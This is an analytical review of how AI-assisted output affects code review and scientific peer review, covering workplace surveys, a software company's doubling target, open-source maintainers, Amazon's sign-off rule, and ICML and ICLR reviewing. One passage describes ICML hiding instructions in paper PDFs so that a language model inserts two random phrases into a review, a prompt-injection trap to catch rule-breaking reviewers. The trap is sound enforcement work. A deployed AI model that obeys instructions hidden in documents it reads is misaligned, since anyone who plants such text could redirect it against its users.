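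The same article reports a 2026 survey of 962 American desk workers by BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab on "workslop", AI output that looks polished but needs substantial repair. About 53% of respondents admitted sending some to colleagues, and this was more common where employers encouraged AI use. The 38% who said they had received it estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month fixing it, which averages out to a fairly small 1.3 hours or so across all respondents. The burden probably falls much more heavily on people whose job is to approve others' work, but the published averages do not show this. All of these figures are the workers' own estimates, and people may be quicker to call a colleague's work slop if they already suspect that AI wrote it.

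Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues reported that people waiting for an approval also put pressure on reviewers. Lowering an official target would do little to relieve this pressure, because it comes from colleagues the reviewer has to keep working with.

### Where the saved time goes

The Danish study is the best evidence on what ordinary workers do with the time AI saves them. Humlum and Vestergaard obtained about 25,000 responses in late 2024 from workers at 7,000 workplaces and linked them to government records of hours, earnings and employment. Among chatbot users, 85% said they used the saved time for other job tasks, about 30% said they spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. Workers could evidently give more than one answer. Spending more time on the same task could mean doing more of it or doing it more carefully.

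These answers are self-reported, but the records provide a check on hours. Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. They found no effect on recorded hours or earnings, and ruled out an average effect above 2% on either. So the saved time mostly went into more work within the same paid day, for no extra pay. Recorded hours may well miss prompts sent over lunch, so the result is compatible with what Ranganathan and Ye observed. Some employers could also have shortened the working week while others lengthened it, leaving the average near zero.

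In the 2025 version of their study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated the average time saving at 3%, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. Even an employer who filled all of that time with extra work would not have put much pressure on reviewers. Savings were larger where employers encouraged chatbot use, supplied the tools and trained people to use them. In those workplaces, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day.

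About 35% of the new AI-related tasks that workers described involved reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. But even where employers promoted chatbots, only about 17% of users had taken on any new tasks. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots also had staffing changes similar to those elsewhere, so there is no sign that they cut jobs because of AI or hired extra people to check its output. In 2026, Meta called off a second round of major layoffs, partly because software bugs linked to reliance on AI had increased, WIRED reported, citing Reuters.

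The Danish results come from a time when most people used chatbots for parts of a task. AI agents can now write entire pull requests, and the gains in software are much larger than 3%. At the company with the doubling target, He and colleagues found that extra working days explained at most a fifth of the rise in output. Most of the rise came from developers submitting more changes per working day, which their colleagues had to review.

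## What happened to code review when AI raised output?

At the company with the doubling target, each reviewer's load doubled, but reviewers commented on roughly as many changes as before. Most of the additional reviews were approvals without comments. About a third of all changes received no human review, up from about a ninth.

### Output followed the tools more than the target

He and colleagues had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, starting well before the company set its target in June 2025. The company sells customer-support software to other businesses and pays for AI coding tools without limiting their use, so its gains are probably larger than most firms would see.

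Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The 246 developers active in both periods increased their output by slightly more than that, so the rise did not come from a change of staff.

To estimate how much of the rise came from AI, the researchers used staggered difference-in-differences. Suppose a developer starts using an AI tool in September and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a rise of 30%. Over the same months, colleagues whose AI use did not change go from 20 to 22, a rise of 10%. The tool's estimated effect is the developer's growth beyond that of the colleagues, about 18% (1.3 divided by 1.1). The method is "staggered" because the 451 developers in the analysis who started using AI did so at different times. Another 113 never did, and their output helps to estimate what would have happened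 without it.

The method assumes that users and non-users would have changed at the same rate if nobody had adopted AI. Before developers started using AI, their output was not rising faster than the comparison group's, which supports the assumption. But developers chose when to start, and some may have changed other habits in the same month.

By the more cautious of the main estimates, a developer's output rose about 12% when they started using AI and reached nearly 1.5 times its old level at the amount of use seen in April 2026. The heaviest users gained far more, and light users gained nothing. The rest of the doubling in output at the company came in early 2026 for users and non-users alike, and He and colleagues cannot tell how much of it AI caused.

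If pressure from the target had driven the rise directly, developers should have submitted more pull requests soon after June 2025, whether or not they used AI. The shift at that date was only about 10%, and it nearly vanished when the researchers also counted developers as AI users if their pull requests carried the company's "created by AI" label. Developers also do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

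These authors do not fit well with a simple account in which managers demand more and staff cut corners to deliver it. The target may still have had an indirect effect, because many developers adopted AI in the months after it.

### Less human attention for each change

The company's total number of pull requests grew more than output per developer, because more people were submitting them. The number of reviewers grew much less.

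| Measure | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | About 2.0 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with only silent human approval | About 50% | Just under 50% |
| Share with an automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

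Reviewers were doing more, even though they reviewed a smaller percentage of pull requests. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 in April 2026. People reviewed 89 of the 100 and about 211 of the 310. The number with written comments from reviewers rose by two-thirds, from 39 to about 65. Silent approvals rose from 50 to about 146, and pull requests with no human review rose from 11 to about 99.

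There were one and a half times as many reviewers, so the rise from 39 to 65 commented reviews was only a slight increase per person. This agrees with the researchers' count for the median reviewer, who commented in about three reviews a month throughout while silently approving roughly twice as many changes. Reviewers may have been reading carefully about as much as they could, though a silent approval can also follow a careful reading that found no problems.

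When reviewers could not keep up, the company merged more changes without human review, which brought the overall wait down. The time it took to finish nine in ten merged changes peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and fell in early 2026. Merged changes that received a written human comment still took longer than they used to. Through early 2025, nine in ten of these were finished within about 63 hours. That figure rose to about 114 hours at its worst and was still around 73 in 2026.

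The order of events suggests that review changed in two steps. Automated review overtook human review in coverage soon after June 2025, when output had hardly risen, so the company did not adopt it merely because its reviewers were already overloaded. Delays then grew through the rest of 2025. Human coverage fell as the delays eased, and late in the period the company began to let some changes through on automated review and approval. But automated review reached every developer at about the same time, so the researchers had no unaffected group to compare against when measuring its effect.

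Reviewers do not seem to have reviewed AI-written code less carefully than other code. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Changes with the AI label were about as likely as others to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. By April 2026, around 90% of all pull requests had the label, so the problem was the number of changes to read.

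Some reviewers may also treat an automated review as a reason to stop reading. Gergely Orosz, who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, has heard from developers that colleagues approve a change if the AI reviewer has no real comments. He adds that people who still review as carefully as before feel overloaded. These are anecdotes, but they describe how automated and human review could fail together, because a reviewer who relies on the tool would miss the problems it missed.

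### Did more errors escape?

If weaker review had let many more faulty changes through, developers should have had to undo or repair more of them. But the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues also found that in the seven days after an AI-labeled change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. This suggests that people were busier in general after an AI-written change, not especially busy repairing it.

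These results are real evidence against an obvious collapse in quality. They are weak evidence about serious errors, for several reasons.

- Reverts miss the errors that developers repair with a new fix, as well as those that nobody has noticed yet.
- The check for later fixes covered only fixes by the same author, in the same repository, within two weeks. It missed a bug that a colleague repaired, or one that surfaced in the third week.
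- The researchers had no records of outages, security flaws or customer complaints, and no measure of how hard the code had become to maintain.
- Developers may have given AI the safer changes, which would make AI-written code look better than it is.

Growth in output also distorts the revert rate. The rate is this month's reverts divided by this month's pull requests, but the reverts may undo changes from an earlier month, when there were fewer pull requests. If output grows by 10% a month and an error typically takes two months to surface, the rate is about 17% too low. The distortion is small if developers usually catch errors within days.

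The number of errors can rise even when the rate is steady. At the April 2026 level of AI use, reverts per developer were an estimated 1.4 times their earlier number, while pull requests of all kinds were 1.8 times theirs. Bug fixes per developer rose faster than total output, to 2.6 times their earlier number. Developers may have been using AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been fixing new ones, but the researchers could not tell which without the company's issue tracker. Part of the increase may not be real, because the researchers sorted changes largely by title and AI tools write clearer titles than people do.

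He and colleagues therefore rule out only a sudden drop in quality. Their measures would have detected many changes breaking within days, but would miss a rare flaw that surfaces after a year, which is more worrying for a safety reviewer. Suppose developers revert two changes in a hundred, and one change in a thousand contains a serious flaw that stays hidden for a year. If weaker review doubled the number of hidden flaws, the revert rate during that year would not change.

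At this company, the first link in the chain, on output, held. The third, on checking per item, held if only checking by people counts. The fourth, on escaped errors, is unresolved because the automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, and the records of reverts and fixes are too coarse to show whether they did.

### What reviewers say has changed

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers reported more hurry and less thorough reviews, which fits the pattern in these logs. However, only 242 to 317 of the survey's 2,590 respondents answered each of the before-and-after questions. Some of the problem is also old or routine. Thirty-five percent of respondents said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, though there is no earlier survey to compare this figure with.

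The changes had become harder to review in some ways. Sixty percent of respondents said they received overly large changes more often, and 13% said less often. Forty-nine percent said authors had become less able to explain their own work, and 26% said more able. Subtly incorrect code was more common for 40% and less common for 26%. But the written descriptions of changes had improved, and respondents were evenly split on whether authors now tested their changes better or worse.

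Newman and colleagues also interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review load. Some of these reviewers used to check changes from colleagues with a long record of working code less closely than changes from newcomers. One interviewee said that now "every PR needs to have the exact same scrutiny", because reviewers cannot tell how much of the work the colleague did or understood. A proper review therefore takes longer even if AI-written code is no worse on average, because reviewers can no longer save time by relying on the author's record.

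Another interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved one problem but would have broken the way almost everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed only after the change had gone into the shared code. This story shows an error getting past review, but not whether it reached customers or whether such errors have become more common.

Developers who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who had not. Yet 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought it had made them faster. Both can be true if the increase in the number and size of changes added more work than the tools saved, or if overloaded reviewers are more likely to try the tools.

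The survey then asked which remedies, apart from AI review, had helped most. Respondents could pick two from those they had used or seen in use.

| Remedy | Used or seen | In top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Reviewers get more context on what the change is for | 36% | 26% |
| Better documentation of unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
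| Managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| Changes must be ready before anyone requests a review | 41% | 15% |
| More people or hours for review | 31% | 11% |
| Training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |
| Meetings or messages about review norms | 22% | 3% |

Reviewers preferred remedies that move work back to the author. Extra people or hours were less popular, and only about a third of the reviewers who had seen this tried put it in their top two. Most of those who had experienced training put it in their top two, although anyone who had seen only one or two remedies had few to choose from. The ranking shows what reviewers find helpful, and they have an interest in getting better-prepared changes. Newman and colleagues did not test whether any of the remedies helps people catch more errors.

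### Open-source maintainers can turn work away

Open-source software is a useful comparison because its volunteer maintainers, unlike employees, can ignore or refuse a stranger's contribution. However, its figures on missing reviews are easy to misread.

Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular GitHub repositories, and visible human participation in only 16%. In repositories where the dataset also included people's pull requests, human participation was nearly equal, at 30.1% for the agents' pull requests and 30.8% for the people's. In those repositories, 29% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, while in the rest the figure works out to about 74%. The low level of review therefore depends heavily on the project, and much of it may predate the agents.

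These percentages also can't be compared with those of He and colleagues. Duma and colleagues treated a pull request with no comments as unreviewed, even though a maintainer might have read and approved it without commenting. They also did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests. A person who tells an agent to try again is taking part in the review but may not have examined the code, so a count of comments can overstate how much checking took place.

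Some changes merged too quickly for anyone to have reviewed them on GitHub. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that 28.3% of 33,707 agent-written pull requests merged in under a minute. The median change among these had 68 added or deleted lines. Nearly all of them came from OpenAI's Codex. 43% of Codex's pull requests merged that quickly, compared with 3% or less for each of the other agents. This difference probably reflects how people used Codex. For example, they may have read its code elsewhere before opening the pull request, and GitHub would have no record of that review. The data cover older agents, so the shares may be quite different now.

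Many reviewers who receive AI-written work from strangers say they have become stricter. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* is based on a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries. About 78% said the number of pull requests needing review had increased. Some 26% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem, and another 35% called them a minor one. Most of those who gave a substantive answer about what they now did differently mentioned more active checking, such as running the code themselves or looking closely at its tests.

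The respondents also said how willing they would be to accept various changes without further explanation if the automated tests had passed. For a reorganization of code meant to leave its behavior unchanged, 52% were willing if a person had written it and 20% if AI had. For simple cleanup, the figures were 86% and 74%. The true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than these gaps, because respondents always answered about human-written code first and the two questions were worded slightly differently. Respondents were also describing what they intended to do, and a tired reviewer with a long queue may act differently.

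Reviewers in the survey resented doing work that the author had skipped. One objected to a change that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Sixty-five percent said a vague, AI-generated description made them more likely to defer or skip a review, and 51% said the same of missing tests. But only 13% said they now left AI-written pull requests until last.

Whole projects have also set rules. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement. The paper also cites an estimate by Afroz and colleagues that AI contributions cut the acceptance rate for one-time contributors' pull requests by about 18%. This protects reviewers' time but disadvantages newcomers who might have become regular contributors.

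Open source shows that maintainers with no target to meet can respond to many more changes by making authors do more of the work before review, instead of weakening the checks. An employee under the doubling target could hardly send half of a colleague's work back unread. The company's merge rate did fall from 91% to 85%, but it responded mainly by automating review.

### More code than finished software

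*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that when developers began using AI tools, their output of finished software increased much less than their output of code. If human review and the steps after it no longer limited output, the two increases should have been similar. The study covered more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

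Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes). They opened about 150% more pull requests and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks such as review. In their model, each stage combines work from the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human effort that has to follow it. If the two inputs had equal weight, an assumption made here only for illustration, the formula for one stage would be

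*Y* = (½ × *X*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *Y* is the output of the stage, *X* is the work arriving from the stage before, and *H* is human effort. Set both inputs to 1 at the start, so that output is also 1. Doubling *X* while *H* stays the same raises output by only 21%, and even an unlimited supply of *X* raises it by no more than 26%. In such a stage, nearly all the benefit of further AI-written code depends on having more people to deal with it, or on automating what they do.

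This seems to conflict with the results at the company that doubled its output, where most of the extra changes merged. But merging a change is not the same as releasing a product, and that company had also automated much of its review. The gap on GitHub also has other possible causes. Much of the additional code may have been experiments that nobody meant to release, and someone still has to decide what to build and get it ready for users. Pull requests rose almost as much as commits, so most of the loss came after code was submitted, but the data do not show how much of it occurred in review.

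The study is better evidence that human work limits finished output than that reviewers are maintaining their standards. Demirer and colleagues had only indirect measures of software quality, so they could not tell whether the additional releases contained more errors. The study also gives managers who want more releases a reason to put pressure on whichever stage is delaying them, which in many teams will be review.

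### Amazon adds a check after outages

In March 2026 Amazon's retail site had several serious outages in a week. One lasted six hours and kept customers from checking out or seeing prices, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Amazon called a large group of engineers to a meeting about the failures. Its briefing note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their features, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The contributing factors in the note included new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established".

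Amazon's junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which relays a Financial Times report. Amazon disputed that AI-written code had caused the outages. According to Wharton, the company said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that the root cause of that incident was an engineer who had acted on inaccurate information.

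The published accounts don't cover how carefully anyone had reviewed the changes involved, so they cannot show that rushed review caused the failures. They do show that Amazon responded to visible and expensive errors by requiring more human checking. It could react within days because customers could not buy anything. But every approval takes senior engineers' time, and if AI-assisted changes keep multiplying, those engineers will face the same choice between letting the queue grow and reviewing each change more quickly.

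## What happened to scientific peer review when papers became cheaper to write?

Submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2026. ICML still found enough reviewers, partly by requiring authors to review. Reviewers at another leading conference have missed invented references, and many reviewers complain of overload. But none of this shows that reviewers miss a larger share of errors than they used to.

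Most of the evidence comes from computer science, where conferences review full papers and are often as prestigious as journals. A conference handles thousands of papers in one batch on a fixed schedule, so it cannot let the queue grow as a software team can. When submissions rise, it has to recruit more reviewers, give each of them more papers, collect fewer reviews per paper, or reject some papers early.

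### How much of the growth comes from AI?

Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Over the same years, submissions to CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, rose from 3,182 to 6,730. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had 7,262 submissions in 2024, according to *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (Boos, 2026), and ICLR reports 19,525 for 2026.

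AI writing tools are only one possible cause. Scientific publishing was already expanding before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design*, cite an estimate that it grew by about 47% between 2016 and 2022. AI has also given researchers more to write about. Felix Navarro, Syriani and Arawjo (2026), in *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI*, found that the number of CHI papers describing systems built on language models roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, while the total number of accepted papers rose by 17.8%.

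*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect of AI as a writing tool, using 2.1 million papers that researchers posted online between January 2018 and June 2024. The researchers left out the core AI fields so that the boom in AI research would not inflate the result. They trained a detector on abstracts from before 2023 and GPT-3.5 rewrites of them, and counted an author as an AI user from the first abstract it flagged as AI-assisted. They then compared each user's output before and after that point with the output of similar authors who showed no sign of using AI.

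Output per author rose by 36.2% on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science. It rose by 52.9% on the biology site bioRxiv and by 59.8% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions gained the most, 43.0% to 89.3% depending on the site, while those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries gained 23.7% to 46.2%. This fits the idea that much of the effort saved was in writing English, which takes native speakers less effort.

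Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect. The detector works only on abstracts and misses authors who edit AI text heavily. The method also counts an author as a new AI user only when they post a paper, so the start of a productive spell may look like an effect of AI.

Even taken at face value, these gains are too small to explain the growth in ICML submissions. If AI had raised every author's output by 59.8%, submissions would have grown by a factor of 1.6. They grew by a factor of nearly 3.8, so other causes would have to account for the remaining factor of about 2.4. AI may well have contributed more since the study's data ended. ICML submissions doubled between 2025 and 2026, when AI tools could do much more of the research as well as the writing. The tools may also have led people to submit who otherwise wouldn't have, an effect that output per author does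 not measure.

### Good writing is no longer a sign of good work

Reviewers used to be able to judge a paper roughly by its prose, because researchers who wrote in precise, sophisticated language had often done their work carefully. Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether this is still true. They scored the complexity of each abstract by the length of its sentences and words, then checked whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024.

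More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication for papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance for AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same pattern.

Publication is an imperfect measure of quality, and papers posted in early 2024 had only a few months to get published. Some reviewers may also recognize AI prose and mark it down regardless of the science. But if the shortcut has failed, reviewers need more time to judge each paper, even if the average paper is no worse. Code reviewers who could no longer rely on a colleague's track record described the same problem to Newman and colleagues. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may fall back on another shortcut, the reputation of the authors and their institutions.

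### Where conferences found reviewers

ICML required authors to nominate a qualified reviewer with every paper, and anyone with four or more submissions had to review or help run the conference. It could reject all of a reviewer's papers if they failed in these duties. Area chairs, who oversee reviewers, also invited 486 extra reviewers for the main track during the review period.

Other conferences have tried to reduce the number of papers that need a full review. According to Felix Navarro and colleagues, the chairs of CHI 2026 wrote of a "diluted review process" and a "collapse in reviewer recruitment", and introduced a new policy for desk rejection, which means turning a paper down before full review. ICLR desk-rejected 779 submissions in 2026 for breaking its rules on procedure or content.

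The main track of ICML 2026 had 17,310 reviewers, who wrote 90,822 reviews of 23,918 papers, or about 5.2 reviews per reviewer and 3.8 per paper. The conference's total of 17,886 reviewers includes some who handled only position papers, a separate track for opinion pieces. At ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about 4.2 each. A researcher who reviewed for both conferences at these rates would have written more than nine reviews.

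Requiring authors to review makes the number of reviewers grow with the number of papers. ICML had one main-track reviewer for every 1.4 papers. If submissions doubled again and this ratio held, the load would stay at 5.2. The software company with the doubling target had no such rule, and the number of changes per reviewer doubled. So a surge in papers does not automatically make output outgrow the capacity to check it, which is the first link in the chain.

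But the extra reviewers may be less experienced. In a survey of people who worked on ICML 2026, most of them reviewers, PhD students were the largest group, at 37%. Students can be diligent reviewers with up-to-date technical knowledge, but they have seen fewer papers go wrong. People who review only because they are required to may also put in less effort than volunteers.

### A randomized trial of rules on AI

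ICML banned reviewers from using language models in 2025. In 2026 it adopted two policies for its main track. Kim and colleagues, some of whom helped run the conference, used these policies for a randomized trial. The conservative policy banned all use. The permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and related work or to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper, suggest points for the review or draft the review.

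Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and did so for 29.4% of papers. Half of the reviewers the organizers asked had no preference. The trial, which did not override anyone's stated choice, had two parts.

- **Papers.** Authors of 16,877 papers accepted either policy. The organizers picked 10% of these at random (1,686) and put them under the conservative policy, while the other 15,191 stayed under the permissive one. Only conservative-policy reviewers read the first group. The second group could have reviewers of both kinds, which makes the contrast weaker.
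- **Reviewers.** The organizers took reviewers who accepted either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed AI. They randomly put 1,008 of them under the conservative policy and 912 under the permissive one. The analysis used 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group, so it compared reviews of the same paper.

| Outcome | Papers under conservative policy | Papers under permissive policy | Permissive minus conservative, same paper |
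|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | Not compared |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 |
| Reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 |
| Length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 |
| Quality as rated by area chairs (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 |

The choice of policy had almost no effect on decisions, scores or confidence. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. Area chairs rated them slightly higher in the first comparison but not in the second, and adjusting for length removed about half of that difference.

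### Many reviewers ignored the rules

After reviewing ended, Kim and colleagues ran an anonymous survey with 1,486 respondents. Of the reviewers under the conservative policy, 22.5% said they had used a language model anyway. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use, such as asking for ideas for feedback (24.2%), drafting an outline or part of the review (16.2%), or identifying the paper's strengths and weaknesses (14.8%). The true rates may be higher, since the survey excluded people the organizers had already caught.

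Many of those who admitted to inappropriate or borderline use blamed workload and time pressure, though others had been unsure what was allowed. Some wrote that "the sense of being overwhelmed by review load" had led them to rely on AI more than they intended. This is direct testimony that pressure changes how people review, but they did not necessarily check less, because 40.7% of permissive-policy reviewers had used a model to check a paper's technical correctness, a use the policy did not address. Among all reviewers who used AI, 76.3% said it saved them time and 76.2% said it improved their reviews. People often misjudge how much AI helps them, so these answers are weak evidence of better reviews.

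Rule-breaking also makes the trial harder to interpret. The researchers used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, to classify the reviews. It labeled 48.2% as human-written among reviewers randomly assigned to the ban, compared with 35.4% under the permissive policy, so the ban changed the apparent authorship of only about 13 in 100 reviews.

The same-paper comparison is consistent with a policy effect on scores of up to about 0.07 points in either direction. If that effect came entirely from those 13 reviews, AI could have shifted each of their scores by as much as half a point on the six-point scale. In the survey, however, 91.5% of permissive-policy reviewers reported using AI, compared with 22.5% of the others. With a difference that large, AI could have shifted scores by only about a tenth of a point. Neither of these rough estimates is reliable, because many uses of AI leave no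 trace in a review's wording and most of the surveyed reviewers had not been randomly assigned to a policy.

### What the trial did not measure

The trial tested the effect of assigning a policy and measured review quality by the opinions of area chairs. Area chairs can judge whether a review is clear, detailed and polite, but they usually do not know which errors the paper contains. Kim and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment at the NeurIPS conference in which evaluators gave better ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding anything useful.

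Equal acceptance rates also do not show that two groups of reviewers are equally rigorous. Both groups could accept 27% of papers while one accepted twice as many papers with false results. To measure the difference, researchers would need to know which papers were wrong, for example by planting flaws in them, as a few small experiments have done.

The trial suggests that a conference can allow limited use of AI without much visible effect on its decisions. Because it did not vary how many papers each person reviewed, it cannot show whether five reviews per person is too many.

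### How ICML caught some offenders

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML's organizers enforced the ban. They hid an instruction in each paper's PDF for language models to include in the review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. A reviewer who gave the file to a model and pasted its answer into the review form would usually submit a review containing both phrases. A person writing their own review would almost never use both by chance, and someone checked every flagged review by hand.

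The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. ICML deleted these reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the reviewer responsible for each had broken the rule. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews had tripped the trap.

These were probably the most careless cases, because the trap was public knowledge for almost the entire review period and a reviewer could defeat it by rewriting the model's text. The trap flagged about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, far below the 22.5% of surveyed reviewers who admitted breaking the ban. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of reviews and the second a share of reviewers.

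Enforcement also used up some of the reviewing capacity it was meant to protect. Area chairs had to find replacements for the deleted reviews, and the organizers expected some reviewers to stop responding after ICML rejected their papers. Some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews, which went to waste.

### How many reviews did AI write?

The most widely quoted estimate, that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, comes from *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025). Pangram sells the detector that produced the figure. Emi ran it on all the reviews, which ICLR publishes. The detector classified 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and found at least some AI involvement in more than half.

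As a check, Emi ran the same detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT. It labeled none of them fully AI-generated, so false alarms on purely human text are probably rare. The check is weaker evidence about reviews that people wrote themselves and then polished with AI, because hardly anyone did that in 2022. Emi's detector has separate categories for edited text, but Kim and colleagues cite a test on 50,156 reviews in which five other detectors frequently labeled polished human reviews as AI-written. The 21% may therefore include some reviews by people who read the paper, formed their own opinion and let a model write it up.

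Emi also found that reviews with more AI involvement were longer and came with higher scores, and concluded that reviewers were handing over their judgment as well as their writing. That may be true of many reviewers, but the higher scores could also arise because reviewers who put in little effort may be both more generous and more likely to use AI. The ICML trial compared randomly assigned reviewers on the same papers and found no difference in scores between the policies, although so many people broke the rules that it could have missed a moderate effect.

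According to ICLR, its organizers ran two detectors and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The organizers did not treat AI text as proof of a bad review, and left the area chairs to judge the quality of each one. This is a sensible way to handle an unreliable detector, but it gives more work to area chairs, who already had an unusually heavy load that year.

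### Invented references in published papers

Language models sometimes produce references to papers that do not exist. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues used a tool that GPTZero sells to scan 4,841 papers NeurIPS had accepted. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper. The scan led them to confirm 100 false references in just over 50 papers, about 1% of those scanned.

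Some of these should have been obvious to anyone who read the reference list. One listed its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another as "Firstname Lastname and Others". At least 13 of the 100 appeared in a single paper. Others were harder to spot because they mixed the real authors of one paper with the title or journal of another.

A paper with an invented reference can still have correct results. NeurIPS suggested, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), that authors might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. But an author who leaves "Firstname Lastname" in a published reference has not checked that reference, and may not have checked other parts of the paper either.

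Nature (2026) describes a separate analysis of nearly 18,000 papers accepted by three computer science conferences. It found that 2.6% of the 2025 papers had at least one reference that might be invented, up from about 0.3% in 2024. The 2.6% is higher than GPTZero's figure, probably in part because the analysis included suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

So this type of error has become several times more common in published papers. That could have happened without any decline in reviewing. Reviewers have seldom looked up every reference, and they had little reason to when authors copied references from real sources. If authors submit nine times as many invented references and reviewers catch the same small share as before, nine times as many will reach publication. To tell whether reviewers became less careful, researchers would also need to know how many invented references the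 papers contained before review and how many the reviewers reported.

Software can also find invented references much more easily than faulty experiments or mistaken proofs. For its 2026 conference, ICLR used a tool that looked up every reference in bibliographic databases and on the web. The tool raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people examined every flagged paper. The organizers rejected every paper confirmed to contain invented references and let authors appeal. Once ICLR knew what to look for, it could stop these errors before publication.

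### What reviewers say about reviewing

Reviewers outside AI conferences are overloaded too. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (Bogner and Verdecchia, 2026) surveyed 120 reviewers in that field, most of them senior academics in Europe or North America. It estimated that the average respondent wrote 25 to 32 reviews a year. Eighty respondents called their load high or very high.

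When asked about obstacles to better reviews, 110 respondents named high workload and competing priorities, 64 said papers were too far from their expertise, and 51 cited a lack of incentives or recognition. When asked about common faults in other people's reviews of the same papers, 82 cited shallow or very short reviews and 20 cited AI-generated ones.

Of the 120 respondents, 103 rated the reviews they wrote as high or very high in quality, but only 29 rated the reviews they received that highly. The respondents may have been unusually conscientious, or they may have overrated their own reviews. The survey covers one year, so it shows that reviewers feel stretched but not that reviews have become shallower.

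A study of major machine learning conferences, which Bogner and Verdecchia cite, estimated that language models had substantially written or modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline, which is another hint about time pressure, and in reviews by people with little confidence in their assessment. The AI-assisted reviews also tended to be shallower, but people who leave reviews to the last minute may have written shallow ones before AI too.

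### Peer review was unreliable before AI

Any decline in the reliability of peer review started from a fairly low level. In 2021, the NeurIPS organizers repeated a 2014 experiment by giving some papers to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on 23% of these papers, according to results quoted by Bogner and Verdecchia. Rerunning the process would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers.

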